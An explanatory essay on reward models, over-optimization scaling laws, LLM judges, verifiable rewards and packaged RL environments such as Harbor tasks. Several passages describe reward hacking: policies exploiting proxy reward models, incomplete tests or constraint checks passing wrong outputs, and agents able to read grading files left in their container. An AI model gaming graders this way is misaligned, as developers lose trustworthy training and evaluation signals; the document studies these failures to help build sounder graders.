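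In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each show two steps, so both have a total reward of −2, and someone who only added up rewards would have no preference. But if the agent walks towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second, most people would choose the first. The agent in the second clip has to walk two steps back before it can make any progress, so its detour adds four steps in all. Knox and colleagues use "regret" to mean the expected return lost through poor decisions, which is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second. In earlier work, Knox and others had found that regret explained a set of real human preferences better than total reward did.

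The regret of a single action is the negative of its optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = q^*(s,a) - v^*(s)$$

where the stars mean that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. GRPO's advantage compares an attempt with the current policy's average, but this one compares an action with the best action available. The best action in any state therefore has an optimal advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. If people choose by regret, a network trained on their choices learns this function, and developers who use its output as a reward are using an advantage as a reward.

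The date bug shows how this could happen. Opening the right file raised the chance of passing from 25% to 40% but earned no reward, because no test had run. A reviewer would still prefer a clip of the agent opening that file to one of it opening an unrelated file. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to score the command highly because it made passing more likely.

The confusion does less damage than one might expect. If the network learned the optimal advantage exactly, an agent that maximized its total score would still behave optimally, because the best action always scores zero and any other action scores less. The agent would also learn faster, because each score shows immediately whether the action was good. It could take the highest-scoring action at every step without needing to look ahead.

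Problems arise when the network learns the function only approximately. Comparisons don't fix the zero point, so the best action in each state might score +0.1 instead of 0. In a task with no time limit or discounting, an agent that can collect +0.1 each time it goes round a loop will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue.

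Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, where they compared agents that maximized the total score with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two kinds performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best circle's total correctly predicted which would do better. A program generated the preferences by the regret rule, so the experiment shows what happens if people choose by regret. The evidence that they do comes from the earlier work.

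Developers trained chatbots such as ChatGPT as if each reply ended the episode, even though a conversation has many turns. Knox and colleagues see no justification for this if the score is a reward, because the training then ignores everything that happens after the reply. But if the score is an optimal advantage, it already reflects how the conversation could go from there, so picking the highest-scoring reply is correct. The code is the same under both readings, but the difference would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation. An arbitrary constant of +1 in each reply's score would then reward the chatbot for dragging the conversation out.

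### When the policy pushes too hard on the score

Christiano and colleagues had already seen a fixed reward model go wrong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long, repetitive rallies. The agent was maximizing a reward model that had captured only part of the aim.

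Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect carefully in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

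They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero if the new policy $\pi$ writes exactly as the starting policy $\pi_0$ does, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that the old one rarely wrote. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

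$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left-hand curve is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ replies and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain as $d$ grows. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then confirmed it with $n$ = 60,000.

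Random error alone would not produce such a decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, however high the proxy score went, so the gold score would not fall. A falling gold score means that these assumptions about noise are wrong or that another factor is also involved, such as errors that get worse among the replies the proxy scores highest.

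Bigger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. RLHF systems often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, as InstructGPT did. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. This offers some support for judging reward models by held-out tests, at least when the labels come from another model.

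The main limitation is that the "gold" standard was also a reward model. The experiment measures how one reward model's scores diverge from another's, and a drop in the gold score doesn't necessarily mean people would like the replies less. The gold model's labels also had none of the disagreement found among human labelers, because it always marked the reply it scored higher as preferred.

Methods without a separate reward model show the same pattern. *Direct alignment* algorithms train the policy directly on the comparisons, using its probabilities to define an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also describes how these policies' win rates change with $d$. Correcting for reply length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. The replies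 were again judged by a model, GPT-4, instead of by people.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their simplified model, replies have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

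$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, so the most they can do is help to find the best of that many. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a gain of 37% for 500 times as much data. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

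The experiments followed this pattern. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores, and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, though $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

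These results suggest that collecting more comparisons helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model, without using human labels or training a policy. They name human preferences and policy training as next steps. So even in 2026, the evidence on over-optimization from all three studies comes from models used in place of people.

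### Prompted judges and rubrics

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for human preferences, but the systems it covers vary widely. Some are networks that output a number, and others are language models that write out a judgement. The survey also includes the implicit rewards of direct alignment, and models that score the correctness of an answer or of a reasoning step. Collecting comparisons from people is expensive, so developers also get them from language models. An early system for training a chat assistant took its harmlessness labels from a language model and its helpfulness labels from people. Other developers skip training a reward model and use an existing language model's ratings directly as the reward.

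Lambert's textbook reproduces a typical prompt for such a judge. The prompt contains a question, two answers, and instructions to choose the better answer by considering factors including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, while ignoring the answers' length and order. A list of criteria like this is called a rubric. For the date bug, the criteria might be whether the patch handles the empty string, leaves other dates alone, and is easy for a maintainer to read.

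Lambert calls these judges "generative reward models" and reports that they tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models. A preference reward model's scores are based on choices that people made, whereas a prompted judge's interpretation of the rubric comes from its earlier training. The judge's developers may not have collected any comparisons for the task, and they have to gather human labels separately to find out whether people agree with it.

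*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward model" broadly. Its "verifier" is a prompted language model rather than a program that runs tests, and the paper also calls this model a "trajectory reward model" because it scores an agent's whole attempt. The prompt describes the task, gives one criterion and shows two attempts, and the model rates each attempt on a 20-point scale.

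An ordinary judge reports only its most likely rating. If it gives one patch a 55% chance of a 14 and a 45% chance of a 15, and another a 90% chance of a 14 and a 10% chance of a 15, both patches get a 14. Kwok and colleagues instead average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 14.45 and 14.10 and breaks the tie. They then average over several criteria and repeated ratings. With ordinary ratings, 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, ended in ties.

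The next step uses the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse. RLHF starts with people's choices and trains scores to fit them, while this method starts with the judge's ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and uses the formula to convert them into preferences for ranking the attempts. Since two scores can differ by at most 1, the formula never gives an attempt more than a 73% chance of being preferred, even when the judge rates one attempt perfect and the other worthless. These numbers can be used to rank attempts, but they don't predict how often a person would choose one over the other.

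Kwok and colleagues tested their judge on Terminal-Bench by checking how often it scored a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task. A finer scale raised this figure from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. They call the system a reward model and use the Bradley-Terry formula, but the ground truth in this test is whether the agent completed the task rather than people's choices.

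The judge's scores also served as a reward during reinforcement learning. A policy rewarded only for success needed about 1.8 times as much experience to learn simulated robot tasks as one trained with these scores, and about 1.1 times as much in GRPO training on mathematics problems.

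## The verification view: a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so nobody has to predict what people would think of it. For example, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem that has a known answer, or run a piece of code to see what it does. In RLVR, such a program computes the reward.

### How answer checking became standard

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open language models. They kept the objective of RLHF, including the KL penalty, and replaced the preference reward model with a verification function $v$:

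$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. After some pilot runs, $\alpha$ was set to 10.

The roughly 30,000 training prompts consisted of grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, competition problems from the MATH dataset, and ordinary requests with a checkable constraint, such as a length limit. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, probably because it had little room to improve.

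The team also tried adding a preference reward model's scores to the verifier's rewards, but this gave noisier results and did less well on GSM8K. They got the best results by starting PPO's value network as a copy of a general preference reward model, which had learned to predict which replies people prefer. Training then taught the value network to predict whether an attempt would earn the reward for a correct answer.

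The team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That name suits a mathematics problem with one stored answer, but it fits code less well because many different programs can pass the same tests.

Rewarding correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Lambert's book lists several groups that tried it on language models in 2022 and 2023, but their methods did not scale as far as later ones. The book names OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) as the first models to use this training successfully, and lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

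*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an initial model, R1-Zero, that was trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating example solutions. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compared their rewards. Each reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. When all 16 attempts use the tags, the second part is the same for each, so only correctness affects the update. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

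By the end of 2025, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues were calling RLVR the dominant way to improve a model after pre-training (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025). They trained their own model on mathematics, code, science, logic, research questions and software engineering, but Raschka wrote in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that the method still applied mainly to mathematics and code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), gave three conditions for a task that a model can practise this way: the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt rewarded automatically.

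Clinical advice and creative writing do not meet the last condition, at least not with an ordinary program. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), rubrics are increasingly the default for training on such tasks. A language model usually applies the rubric.

### What each kind of verifier compares

Answer matching compares the end of a reply with a stored answer. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes its answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and the program finds the box by text search and compares its contents with the stored answer, 77. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues' program took the last number in the reply instead. If a solution ended "so she earns 18 dollars in 7 days", that program would take 7 as the answer rather than 18.

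An exact comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists this as a weakness of rule-based checks. A symbolic check can avoid some of these errors by subtracting one expression from the other and testing whether the result simplifies to zero, so that $(x+1)^2$ matches $x^2+2x+1$. Neither method checks the reasoning, so an attempt at the primes question that leaves out 2 and 13 and counts 15 as a prime still gets 77 and receives full reward.

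Some stored answers are sentences, which are harder to compare with a model's reply. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to check boxed answers and a trained model to check whether a free-form reply matches its reference. For free-form replies, the ground truth is still a stored answer, but a neural network makes the comparison.

A constraint check tests one property of the text. For each type of constraint in the Tülu 3 prompts, such as a word limit, a short function tests whether the reply obeys it, but not whether the reply answers the request. If the prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in under 50 words, a ten-word reply about football would pass. Lambert and colleagues report that their models over-optimized on prompts of this kind.

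Unit tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Lambert's textbook uses a function that should return the $n$-th Fibonacci number (each is the sum of the two before it), with tests that expect 0, 1 and 55 for $n$ = 0, 1 and 10. An incorrect function that returns $n$ when $n$ is below 2, and 55 otherwise, passes all three. Running tests can also be slow. DeepSeek used unit tests for competition problems but did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each evaluation took too long.

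A proof checker needs no stored answer. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether each step follows logically from earlier ones and whether the last step is the statement to be proved. It accepts any valid proof, including one nobody has thought of before.

When an agent uses applications, the verifier often checks the state the agent leaves them in. NVIDIA's *Environments*, a documentation page for its NeMo Gym toolkit, lists "state matching" among the common patterns. For example, if an agent has to cancel one order in a simulated shop, the verifier compares the shop's database afterwards with the expected one. A verifier that checks only that order will pass an agent that also cancelled somebody else's, while one that compares every field in the database may fail a good attempt because a timestamp differs. The date bug example combines state checking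 with unit tests, since the hidden tests run on the repository as the agent leaves it.

### The case for a program

DeepSeek's researchers did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, because retraining the models takes a lot of computing power, and because the extra network complicates training. An earlier DeepSeek report had described rules as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

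DeepSeek's training schedules fit the first reason. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for all 10,400 steps. The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400, because the team found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The comparison is loose, since the two runs had different tasks and different starting models.

Karpathy had made a similar complaint about RLHF in August 2024, in a post that Willison also quotes. He wrote that developers can't run it for long before the model learns to game the reward model. RLVR seemed to remove that limit. Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that it trains against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", which allows much longer optimization. By his account, RLVR gave so much capability for its cost that labs used computing power for it that they had meant for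 pre-training.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) makes the strongest claim, which is that tying the reward to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker.

There is a good argument for these statements. Gao and colleagues' proxies became less reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point, but a program that compares a number with 77 works just as well on a reply unlike any earlier ones. Verma adds in *What Broke & Why* that a program needs almost no computation to return a score, and that developers can read the program and work out what behaviour it encourages.

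"Non-gameable" is still too strong. Srivastava and Aggarwal add in the same discussion that if a test suite isn't exhaustive, the policy will "aggressively exploit coverage gaps". A model can't fake a successful compile, but a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. The survey's first claim holds only where the check covers everything the task requires.

The Tülu 3 experiments also showed over-optimization, even though a program supplied the reward. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some of that drop may have come from losing abilities that the reward never measured, rather than from gaming the check. Lambert's textbook is more optimistic, describing models as robust to over-optimization in mathematics and code.

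### "Verifier", "reward function" and "reward model"

In 2021, the OpenAI researchers who released GSM8K used "verifier" for a network they had trained to judge whether a solution was correct. They needed it to choose among solutions to problems whose answers the system did not have. During training the answers are available, so a program can look them up. Three years later, Lambert and colleagues used "verifier" for a program that extracts a number from a solution to one of the same problems and compares it with the stored answer.

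The same change made "reward model" an awkward term. In machine learning, a model usually has parameters that a developer fits to data, and an answer check has none. The check also outputs the reward itself, while the textbook's reward model predicts it. A footnote in the Tülu 3 report describes the objective as nearly the same as in RLHF, but "with a reward function instead of a learned reward model". Srivastava and Aggarwal also write the RLVR reward as a function.

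DeepSeek kept the older term, "reward model". Its V3 report describes both a "rule-based" reward model and a "model-based" one, a distinction that makes sense only if "reward model" means anything that computes a reward. The R1 report explains why the team avoided *neural* reward models for reasoning, but it still credits its results to a "rule-based reward model".

The word "verifier" has no settled meaning either. Srivastava and Aggarwal use it for both trained networks and programs, and reserve "RLVR" for checks that are deterministic and reproducible. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) uses "rubric verifier" for a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to decide whether a reply meets each criterion in a rubric, with a set of reference labels as the ground truth. NVIDIA's documentation uses "verifier" for anything that scores an attempt, and its examples include language model judges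 and reward models as well as exact matching and tests. By that definition, a preference reward model is a verifier. Senghaas and colleagues built their training tasks with the software library "verifiers", which covers the tasks and the agent's interactions as well as the scoring.

### A repeatable check and a sufficient one

"Verifiable" can mean that a check is repeatable, so that the same output always gets the same score. It can also mean that the check is sufficient: any output that passes has done the task. With $g(x,y) = 1$ when an output does what the designer wanted, and 0 when it doesn't, a sufficient check satisfies

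$$v(x,y) = \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; g(x,y) = 1$$

A program can give the same output the same reward every time without checking whether the answer is right. While training R1, for example, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to check answers deterministically does not determine what to reward or by how much.

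Repeatability doesn't explain why a check is hard to game, because trained reward models can be repeatable too. A network that outputs one number gives the same reply the same score every time, apart from small rounding differences. Repeatable errors can even do more harm than random ones. If a verifier makes random mistakes on 10% of attempts, a right patch gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right patches. But if a deterministic verifier passes one particular wrong patch, that patch always gets a reward of 1, the same as a right one, and the policy will learn to write it if that patch is easier to produce.

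Verma writes that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". How closely the proxy matches the goal depends on the kind of check, and formal proofs and software tests fall short in different ways.

The 40 tests for the date bug run the function on a limited number of strings, so a patch that crashes on a string of spaces can pass. Tests may also fail to measure qualities users care about, such as speed. The Fibonacci function that Lambert's textbook gives as a correct solution calls itself twice for any input above 1. It passes its three tests quickly but would need about 41 billion calls to compute the 50th Fibonacci number.

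A proof can cover every string. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer writes a specification of what a function must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for all permitted inputs. If the specification for the date function required only that it return nothing for an empty string, a function that returns nothing for *every* string would meet it, and the proof would be valid. A better specification would define which strings count as dates and what the function must return for each, and require it to return nothing for all others. A function that crashes on a string of spaces could not meet that specification. But whoever writes it has to decide whether "3/4/2026" is in March or April, and if they choose the month that the maintainers did not intend, the verifier will accept code that gets such dates wrong.

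Theorem proving has the same weakness. If someone translating a problem into a formal language accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them. A policy that finds the contradiction can prove the statement without solving the original problem, and the checker will correctly accept the proof.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a training run in which Dafny supplied the reward, with credit for successive stages of building and verifying the code. The average reward on held-out problems rose sharply to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. But the paper cautions that the reward curve measures how well the model satisfies the verification pipeline, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks".

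With a formal proof, people at least know where to look for the mistake. A mathematician can read the theorem's statement, which may be a few lines long, and the definitions it uses, then rely on the checker for a proof of thousands of lines. For the date bug, the maintainers could read all 40 tests and agree with every one, but they would still have to think of the string of spaces themselves.

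## The industry view: an environment is tasks, tools and a grader sold together

Training a model on the date bug requires the bug report, the repository as it stood before the repair, and a computer on which the agent can edit and run the code, as well as the 40 hidden tests. Companies now build these parts and sell them together as an "RL environment".

### What a buyer receives

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, some from startups that sell environments and others from companies that train models. The interviewees are anonymous and some are sellers, so their figures are informed estimates.

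Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, plus the context that determines what those actions do, such as a file system or a simulated application. A task is a prompt that sets an objective, plus a grader that measures how far the model met it. Vendors often sell an environment and its tasks together as a Docker container, a bundle of programs and files that starts in the same state every time.

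Their first example is a code repository with tests, as in the date bug example. Others are clones of commercial products. In a clone of Airbnb, the agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. It reads a structured description of the page and responds with clicks and typed text, and the grader checks its final answer. In a clone of Excel, the agent might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

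One spreadsheet clone can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often has just one task, because preparing another repository takes relatively little work. Some people in the industry use "environment" for one container with one task, and others use it for a whole collection of containers.

This makes published counts and prices hard to compare. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by Prime Intellect, a company that makes open-source training tools, has "365,000+ Environments" in its title but refers to about 365,000 *tasks* in its text. Four months earlier, *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) reported more than 500 environments on the company's sharing site. Lee also gives an average cost of about $4 for an environment that a coding agent generates automatically, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of the messaging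 app Slack.

### The date bug, file by file

Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, stores each task as a folder with five parts, which its *Overview* describes. The date bug fits this layout easily.

The file `instruction.md` contains the text the agent reads, which here is the user's bug report.

The `environment/` folder usually contains a Dockerfile, a recipe for building the container. For the date bug, the recipe would install the right version of Python and copy in the repository as it stood before the repair. It should also leave out later commits, the changes that programmers saved after that point. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model might otherwise find the repair there.

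The `test.sh` script in the `tests/` folder runs the 40 tests. As Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* explains, the script then writes 1 or 0 to `reward.txt`. A grader that produces several numbers can write them to `reward.json`.

The `solution/` folder contains a script that applies a reference solution, in this case the maintainers' own patch. Harbor doesn't require one, but public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench do.

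The last part is `task.toml`, the settings file. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* says this file contains descriptive data, time limits, processor and memory allowances, and environment variables. These settings can determine the score. If the 40 tests take ten minutes to run and the settings allow five, even a correct patch can't pass.

Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes how a training program uses such a folder. At the start of each rollout, the program builds a fresh container and gives the model the instruction. Each tool call runs a command in the container. When the rollout ends, the program runs the test script once and reads the number. For a group of eight attempts, it does this eight times from the same folder.

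The agent and the grader often use the same container, so the grading files have to stay out of it until the agent has finished. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists copying the tests into the container image as a common error under the older Terminal-Bench format, which Harbor's new layout prevents. Prime Intellect found that two public collections it adapted, R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE, left grading files where an agent could read them. Its versions hide those files during the attempt and restore them for scoring.

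The folder contains no model, no training algorithm and no harness to pass the model's commands to the container. Harbor compares a task to a software package that developers can maintain separately and use with other frameworks.

### Six definitions and the textbook's parts

In Harbor's format, "environment" is the name of one folder inside a task. NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Gym toolkit uses the word for everything except the model: the dataset of tasks, the harness, the verifier and the state that changes as the agent acts. Another page of the same documentation, *Environment Components*, divides the toolkit into three servers. One runs the attempt, one produces the model's text, and one supplies the tasks, tools and scores.

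Prime Intellect's verifiers library splits an environment into a taskset, a harness and a runtime, which runs the containers. Each task has functions to prepare the repository and compute the reward. The split lets a developer run the same tasks with a different harness or on different machines by changing one setting.

OpenEnv, an open-source project, defines an environment by how other programs communicate with it. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), written by the project's maintainers, describes three commands that a training program calls: `reset()` to start an episode, `step()` to submit an action and `state()` to get the current state. The results include an observation, a reward and whether the episode has ended. This interface is close to the textbook's loop and works equally well for a word game and a calendar.

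The narrowest definition comes from Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*. They write an environment as

$$E = (I, \mathcal{P}, R)$$

where $I$ is an input template, $\mathcal{P}$ is a program that generates problems, and $R$ is a verifier. In their sorting environment, the template asks for a list of numbers in ascending order, the generator picks the numbers, and the verifier compares the reply with the output of a sorting program. There are no tools, and nothing changes while the model works.

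The table matches these definitions to the parts of a Markov decision process.

| Definition | Starting states | Actions | Transitions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and Denain | the task's prompt and the initial files | part of the environment | part of the environment | the grader, which belongs to the task |
| NVIDIA | dataset | tool calls, through the harness | state | verifier |
| Prime Intellect | taskset | harness | runtime | taskset |
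| Harbor | instruction and container | left to the harness, outside the task | container | test script |
| OpenEnv (Agentic AI Foundation) | `reset()` | the environment's own action types | `step()` | a number that `step()` returns |
| Zeng and colleagues | template and generator | the whole reply | none | verifier |

The definitions differ most in how they treat the agent's actions. Prime Intellect and Harbor leave the choice of tools largely to the harness, so an agent that can only type commands faces a different decision process in the same date-bug folder than an agent that also has a code editor. Whether the harness belongs to the agent or to the environment is a separate dispute.

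A package of 500 tasks has 500 graders, while the textbook's environment has a single reward function. The two descriptions agree if the state includes the task's number. Let the state be $s = (i, w)$, where $i$ is the task and $w$ is everything in the container. To begin an episode, the training program picks a task $i$ and loads its starting contents $w_i^0$. The agent's commands change $w$ but never $i$. With $v_i$ as the grader for task $i$, the reward is

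$$r = \begin{cases} v_i(w) & \text{when the attempt ends}\\ 0 & \text{before that}\end{cases}$$

Barber and Denain similarly say in a note that, in the traditional terms, a task is a starting state. A spreadsheet clone with 500 tasks is then one decision process with 500 starting states. A collection of 500 repositories is also one decision process, although its starting states have much less in common. Both usages of "environment" are consistent with the mathematics, which may be why neither has become standard.

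Some packages leave out the transitions. Most of Prime Intellect's search tasks consist of questions and a scoring method, and the harness supplies the search tool. The result of a search depends on that tool and, if it searches the live web, on what the web contains that day. One exception is BrowseComp-Plus, which includes a search tool and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so runs are repeatable.

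Packages also contain things that the textbook definition doesn't include. One is a reference solution, since a decision process doesn't need an example of success. Another is a rule that makes tasks harder as the model improves. In Zeng and colleagues' system, each environment starts with its easiest problems. Once the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the current hardest level, the generator adds a harder level, such as longer lists for sorting. The distribution of starting states therefore depends on the policy, whereas in the textbook definition it is fixed.

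### The start state must score 0 and the reference solution 1

Before training on a task, developers can check its grader at two points. With $w^0$ as the container's starting contents and $w^*$ as its contents after someone applies the reference solution, the grader $v$ must satisfy

$$v(w^0) = 0, \qquad v(w^*) = 1$$

For the date bug, the 40 tests must not all pass on the original repository, and they must all pass after the maintainers' patch.

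If the original repository scores 1, an agent can earn the full reward by submitting it unchanged. Attempts that edit the code and break something score 0, so training pushes the model towards doing nothing. If the reference solution scores 0, correct work probably does too, and the model either learns nothing from the task or learns whatever unintended trick passes.

Prime Intellect ran both checks on public collections of software tasks. It first graded each task without any edits and removed those that already scored as solved. It then applied each reference patch in a fresh container and retried failures up to ten times, to separate tasks that were always broken from tasks whose results varied. Random test failures add up. If each of 40 tests fails at random 1% of the time, a perfect patch passes all of them only 67% of the time.

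The share of tasks lost varied greatly. R2E-Gym kept 4,522 of its 4,578 tasks, and most of the rejected ones had tests that depended on timing or the network. Scale-SWE lost about 15%, keeping 17,202 of 20,181, and Multi-SWE lost more than half, keeping 2,232 of 4,703.

A grader can pass both checks and still be unsound, because they test only one wrong result and one right result. An ideal grader would satisfy $v(w) = g(w)$ for every $w$ that an agent could produce, where $g$ again marks what the designer wanted. Suppose the date task had only its two fail-to-pass tests, both of which use an empty string. The original code would score 0 and the maintainers' patch would score 1, so the task would pass validation. But a patch that returned nothing for *every* string would also score 1.

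The reference check is especially weak at finding false negatives. If the tests require a particular helper name, the original patch passes because it uses that name, while a correct patch with a different name fails. As Prime Intellect points out, validation with the reference patch cannot detect this problem, and training then penalizes the model for correct work.

A solution from someone who has not seen the reference would be a better test. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described such a "blind solve" as a way to show that a task is feasible when models never pass it. It would also show whether the grader accepts a correct answer other than the reference. To check for false positives, a developer could write several plausible but wrong patches and confirm that the grader rejects each one. Neither method covers every possible patch, and audits of finished packages still find faulty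 graders.

A grader can also fail to run. According to OpenEnv's maintainers, one of them trained a model to paint watercolours by writing code, and the system gave a score of zero whenever rendering timed out or a scorer was unavailable, which penalised the model for server faults. He changed the system to return no score in those cases and left the affected attempts out of the group.

### One package, three uses

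Every attempt at a task produces a transcript and a score, and developers can use that pair in three ways. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the date bug and two pass. As a benchmark, the task yields a success rate of 25%. For reinforcement learning, GRPO uses all eight scores. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, a developer keeps only the two passing transcripts.

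The Tencent Hy Frontier Team's *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a project that produced material for all three. The team trained a model to operate desktop software from screenshots. They had agents attempt tasks in working applications, filtered the transcripts, and trained the model to imitate them. They also paired tasks with verifiers for reinforcement learning and built a separate benchmark of 100 office tasks. A transcript alone isn't enough to determine whether an attempt succeeded, so in both training and testing a verifier inspects the computer's final state.

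Reinforcement learning is the main reason labs buy environments. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that reinforcement learning accounted for perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests as benchmarks did. Imitation is more practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder said that labs behind the leaders tended to prefer imitation because reinforcement learning is difficult at large scale. Sellers often can't tell which use a customer has in mind.

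The three uses have different requirements for a task. A task that no current model can do is useful in a benchmark, because it can measure later progress, but it gives reinforcement learning no signal. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 15% in a group of eight attempts and 73% in a group of 64.

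Errors in the grader also matter more in training than in evaluation. If a benchmark has 500 tasks and the grader passes a wrong patch on one of them, the final result is off by at most 0.2 percentage points. In training, the model can learn to produce that kind of patch and use it on other tasks. Once a model has trained on a set of tasks, its score on them no longer shows how well it would do on new ones.

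### Prices and the market in 2026

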